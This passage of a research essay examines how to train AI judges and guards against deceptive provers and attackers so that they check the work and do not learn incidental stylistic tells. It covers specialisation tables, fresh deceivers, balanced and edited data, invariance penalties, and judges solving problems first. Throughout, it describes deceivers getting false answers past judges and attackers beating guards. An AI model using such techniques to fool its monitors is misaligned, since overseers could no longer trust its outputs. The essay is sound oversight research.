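If developers have several judges, each trained with a different opponent, they can test every judge against every opponent. A judge's score will usually fall when it leaves its own opponent, but this could simply mean that the other opponents are subtler. The better comparison is between judges facing the same opponent. For judges A and B, with $a_{ij}$ as the accuracy of judge $i$ against the opponent of judge $j$, a measure of specialisation is

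$$\frac{a_{AA} + a_{BB} - a_{AB} - a_{BA}}{2}$$

Suppose judges A and B score 93% and 90% against their own opponents, but 60% and 55% against each other's. On average, they score 34 points higher against their own opponents. If both judges instead score 92% against A's opponent and 70% against B's, that difference is zero, because B's opponent is harder for both judges by the same amount.

*Peer Pressure* (2026) shows why a single column of such a table isn't enough. It trained an attacker together with a guard, a judge that tries to block harmful requests. The final attacker succeeded 9.3% of the time against this guard and 27.8% against WildGuard, an existing guard not involved in the training. The co-trained guard may be better in general, or just more familiar with this attacker. Testing both guards on an attacker trained against WildGuard would help distinguish these explanations.

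A full table can also show that the newest opponent isn't always the strongest. *FORK* (2026) tested four attackers against five versions of a guardrail, all saved from one training run. The third attacker did best against the first three guardrails, the second attacker against the fourth, and the last attacker against the last guardrail. But the table used only 65 cases, all from the training set, and some of the reported gains between attackers amount to about one case.

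Averages can hide these differences. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) compared strategies that language models had written for adversarial games and found that one method's strategies beat another's in direct matches despite scoring lower on the benchmark.

Specialisation can come from narrow training rather than a tell if the two opponents make different kinds of error. Planting one opponent's errors in text written in the other's style would separate the two explanations. The table also can't reveal a tell that all the opponents share, and a shared tell is likely if they come from one model family.

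### A fresh deceiver

Kirchner and colleagues used new sneaky-only provers, but these came from the same family as the provers in the verifier's training data. A stronger test would be to train a model with different starting weights against the frozen judge, rewarding it for getting wrong answers accepted.

Developers should record how often the judge accepts the new deceiver's false answers before and after training the deceiver against it. The tell-reading judge in the worked example accepts 98% of them before this training, because the new deceiver never had the tell. A judge that relies on the check accepts 20% at first, and the rate rises only as the deceiver finds errors that the check misses. The initial rate is therefore better evidence of whether a judge relies on tells, while the number of training steps needed to fool the judge measures its robustness more broadly.

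A judge can fail after such training even if it hasn't learned any tell. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write answers to school maths problems and judge them without knowing the correct answers. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

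The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges that were not part of the training. A Gemma judge accepted 76% of the wrong answers written before the training and 92% of those written after it. For a Llama judge, the rate rose from 48% to 57%. The wrong answers that fooled the original judge had become shorter and neater, but their arithmetic was still wrong. If a new deceiver fools a co-trained judge, developers should therefore test its answers on a judge that was not trained against the old opponent. If only the co-trained judge is fooled, it is more likely that it had learned the old opponent's tells.

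A deceiver's failure to fool a judge proves little on its own. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which studies detectors of manipulated classifier inputs, notes that a detector may withstand fixed attacks but fail once the attacker optimises against its score. An attack can also fail because the optimisation went badly. Developers can partly rule this out by checking that the same training procedure produces deceivers that fool other judges.

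### Balancing correct and incorrect answers within each role

Several changes to training could stop a judge from relying on a tell. The most direct is to give it equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from each role. A pure tell adds nothing once the source is known, so if half the answers from every source $s$ are false,

$$P(F \mid T) = \sum_s P(F \mid s)\,P(s \mid T) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s P(s \mid T) = \frac{1}{2}$$

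This holds for every pure tell, including those nobody has noticed. In the worked example, the phrase now appears in $0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 50\%$ of false answers and 50% of true ones. Its likelihood ratio falls from 13.7 to 1, so the best judge uses only the check.

This leaves developers with less data. With 1,000 answers from each role, they keep only 200 of the 2,000, or one in ten, as in the earlier example. In general, if a share $m$ of the answers is misaligned, they keep a share $2m$.

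They could instead keep everything and give each of the 100 misaligned answers 19 times the weight of an aligned one. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample gives

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{(1900 \times 1 + 100 \times 19)^2}{1900 \times 1^2 + 100 \times 19^2} = 380$$

This is nearly twice as good as discarding answers, but a large judge could memorise the 100 heavily weighted answers and keep using the tell for everything else.

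The sneaky prover also gives fewer misaligned (correct) answers as it improves. Kirchner and colleagues continued their runs with the CGC reward until fewer than 5% of the sneaky prover's answers were correct. Earlier snapshots of the prover give more correct answers but may write differently, so the answers would need to be balanced separately within each snapshot.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a related filter for the opposite purpose, to make a discriminator learn how people write. The discriminator learns to tell a language model's answers from human ones. The model answers in its training data have all passed a correctness check, so it can't identify them by their errors. A separate checker decides whether an answer is right, and the discriminator's score counts only if the answer passes.

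### Minimally edited pairs

Developers can create the missing answers instead of discarding most of the data. They can repair the error in a sneaky answer, or add an error to a correct helpful one, and change nothing else. If they do this for all 2,000 answers, they get 4,000, and exactly half of each role's answers are correct.

The best controlled evidence for editing comes from reward models, which are judges whose scores developers use to train language models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that adds two kinds of answer pair to the reward model's training data. In the first kind, a language model makes an answer better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. In the second, two answers appear under an unrelated question, and the reward model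 learns to score them equally.

A simplified scoring rule shows why both kinds are useful. Suppose the judge's score is $V = aT + bC$, where $T$ is 1 if the answer has the tell and $C$ is 1 if it passes a check. An answer and its edited twin have the same style, so the difference between their scores is

$$\Delta = b(C_1 - C_2)$$

Comparing twins teaches the judge a larger $b$ but puts no pressure on $a$, which the original data still reward. Two answers to an unrelated question are equally useless, so any difference in their scores must come from something like $a(T_1 - T_2)$. For these pairs, the training loss is

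$$-\frac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

It is lowest when $\Delta = 0$, which pushes $a$ towards zero. TRAIL's constraint on early video frames followed the same logic, because any preference in data with no task information must be based on something irrelevant.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, where a reward model must pick the better of two answers. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, ordinary training reached 81.2% accuracy, an earlier data-augmentation method called RRM reached 82.5%, and Crome reached 87.8%. Most of the gain over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. On difficult chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six combinations of model and training method.

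They also used reWordBench, which alters the test material without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. It made the reward model less sensitive to style, but much of that sensitivity remained. Its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on the unaltered benchmark, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM.

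In a further comparison, every version of Crome that included pairs that should score equally did better than a version with only the edited pairs, as the scoring rule above would predict. One version used paraphrases of the same answer as its equal pairs. Srivastava and colleagues warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content, and that the style changes it produces may not resemble those in the answers a reward model scores in use.

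Crome's reward models weren't trained against an opponent, so these results don't show whether the method would work in a prover-verifier game. In such a game, the judge could exploit any recognisable mark the editing model leaves. In the worked example, 95% of the edits to helpful answers add an error and 95% of the edits to sneaky answers repair one. Half of all edited answers are correct, so the mark alone doesn't help the judge, but combining it with the prover's tell lets the judge identify whether an answer is correct 93.2% of the time. Having the same model lightly rewrite the originals too should make this combination harder to learn.

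Developers can also target their edits at a particular bias, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does for reward models. It notes that untargeted edits sometimes fail because they aren't varied enough. Targeted edits avoid this problem but leave in place any tell that nobody thought to look for.

### Adding a second deceiver

Another way to weaken a tell is to train the judge on a deceiver that lacks it. Suppose developers replace half of the sneaky answers with false answers from the new deceiver, which uses the phrase only 2% of the time. The helpful role now supplies half of the data, and each deceiver supplies a quarter. Among answers without the phrase, the shares of the whole dataset that are false and true are

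$$\text{false: } 0.025 \times 0.98 + 0.2375 \times 0.02 + 0.25 \times 0.98 = 0.274$$
$$\text{true: } 0.475 \times 0.98 + 0.0125 \times 0.02 = 0.466$$

A flag from the check multiplies the odds of falsehood by 8, so a flagged answer without the phrase now has odds of $8 \times 0.274 / 0.466 = 4.7$ to 1 of being false. In the original data these odds were 0.58 to 1, and the judge accepted such answers. The best judge now rejects them, but it still accepts unflagged answers without the phrase and still rejects every answer that contains the phrase.

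The new deceiver gets a false answer accepted only if the answer avoids the phrase and isn't flagged, which happens $0.98 \times 0.20 = 19.6\%$ of the time, down from 98%. But accuracy on the original provers drops from 93.2% to 91.3%. An ideal judge would use the check if slightly more than 5% of the sneaky answers were replaced. A real network would probably need more, since so few examples provide only a weak training signal.

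This works because the second deceiver has no tell of its own. Suppose instead that it used a different phrase in 98% of its answers, and everyone else used that phrase in 2%. The odds that a flagged answer with neither phrase is false would fall back to 0.59 to 1, and the judge would accept such answers. A third deceiver that used each phrase 2% of the time would get 96% of its false answers accepted. Holding out part of the training data when a debater writes debates, as the scam-video study did, doesn't solve this problem, because the debater's style can be the same on every video.

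### Larger populations of opponents

With more opponents, the judge has more tells to learn, and checking the work may become the easier option. *Population-Based Multi-Objective Training of Discriminators for Semi-Supervised GANs* (2026) trains a group of discriminators against a group of generators. It scores discriminator $i$ by its average loss over the set $O(i)$ of generators it faces:

$$\hat{L}_i = \frac{1}{|O(i)|}\sum_{j \in O(i)} L_{ij}$$

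In its experiments, every discriminator faces every generator. Averaging the loss across opponents can still favour a judge that does very well against nine and fails against the tenth. Minimising the loss against the hardest opponent would prevent this, but one opponent with nearly undetectable errors could then dominate the training.

*Peer Pressure* makes a controlled comparison between a guard trained against a frozen attacker and one co-trained with a changing attacker. The final attacker succeeded 18.6% of the time against the first guard and 9.3% against the co-trained one, so a changing opponent clearly helped. Attackers from a quarter and halfway through training succeeded against the co-trained guard only 5.1% and 6.4% of the time, so it hadn't forgotten them. But all these attackers came from the co-trained guard's own training run, so it may have learned a tell they shared.

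Training a judge against varied opponents helps it with unfamiliar deceivers only if those opponents differ in their incidental habits. Ten snapshots of one prover probably differ less in these habits than two provers from different model families. Using several families takes more training, because each prover has to learn separately to deceive the judge.

### Invariance penalties

With several opponents, developers can also penalise the judge for relying on features whose meaning changes from one to the next. The penalty that Ovinnikov and Buhmann applied to imitation-learning discriminators is called invariant risk minimisation. Let $f$ be the judge's score and $L_e$ its loss in setting $e$, such as one opponent or one round of training. The judge then minimises

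$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial L_e(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The derivative measures whether multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that setting. If it would, the judge is not confident enough or too confident there, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily this counts.

Suppose the first setting is the original example, and in the second the deceiver uses the phrase as rarely as the helpful prover does. Half of the answers are false in each setting. The judge that uses only the tell gives scores of $\pm 2.62$, the logarithm of 13.7. These scores are exactly right in the first setting, so the derivative is 0. They are far too confident in the second, where the derivative is 1.13 and the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is 1.28. A judge that uses only the check has no penalty in either setting,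 because a flag means the same thing in both.

The penalty fails if the tell is equally reliable in both settings, as it is when both contain the original sneaky prover. A judge can also avoid the penalty by recognising the setting. If other marks in the text reveal which deceiver is involved, the judge can use the tell for one and the check for the other. Its scores are then right in each setting, but it hasn't learned how to treat a third deceiver. A judge that has memorised every training label also incurs almost no penalty, because its loss is already close to zero in every setting.

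The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, is also hard to choose. In Ovinnikov and Buhmann's navigation task, the best value ranged from 0.01 to 10, depending on the imitation method and how often the discriminator was updated, and in one case no penalty was best. With the imitation method AIRL and two discriminator updates per round, the strongest penalty worsened the average score from −34,177 to −45,377. Ovinnikov and Buhmann could compare penalty strengths because they had the true reward. A developer who trains a judge because they lack a reliable score would find the choice harder.

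### Making the judge answer first

Zhou tested a change that requires no new training data. When told to recompute each answer before judging it, the Qwen judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers from self-play. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the candidate answer in both cases. Zhou concludes that seeing it had influenced the judge's supposedly independent calculation.

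In the strictest version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the candidate and accepts only an exact match. The style of the solution can't affect the verdict, because the judge never reads it. A wrong answer gets through only if the judge makes the same mistake, so

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) \leq 1 - \text{the judge's accuracy on those problems}$$

The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of 7% on the share of wrong answers it accepts. In practice, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. Zhou then used the judge's verdicts as the training reward, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the deception but left the model's accuracy at maths roughly the same.

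This method requires the judge to be able to solve the problem. On programming tasks, writing a solution first helped larger judges but made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. Developers often use a judge on work that it couldn't have produced, where the method offers little protection. An exact match also requires a short final answer, which an essay or a legal argument doesn't have.

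### Correctness labels and known tells

The methods differ in what developers need to know beforehand.

| Change | Correctness labels | Must the tell be known? |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing within each role | Required, along with each answer's role | No |
| General edited pairs | The edit can supply a label | No |
| Edits aimed at one bias | The edit can supply a label | Yes |
| More deceivers | Required | No, but some deceivers must lack it |
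| Invariance penalty | Required, along with each answer's setting | No, but its link to falsehood must vary |
| Judge answers first | Not required | No |

Changing the prover's reward, as Kirchner and colleagues did with SRC, doesn't require a known tell either, but that reward depends on correctness labels.

Edited pairs are the most promising option for tasks without known answers, because developers don't need to know whether the original was right. If they add a false statement to a report, the edited version is worse even if the original already contained mistakes, and a judge trained on comparisons can learn from that difference. Confirming that an edit has repaired a report is much harder, since an unnoticed error may remain. But if developers can only add errors, the edited version will always be the worse one, and the editing model's style will become a tell.
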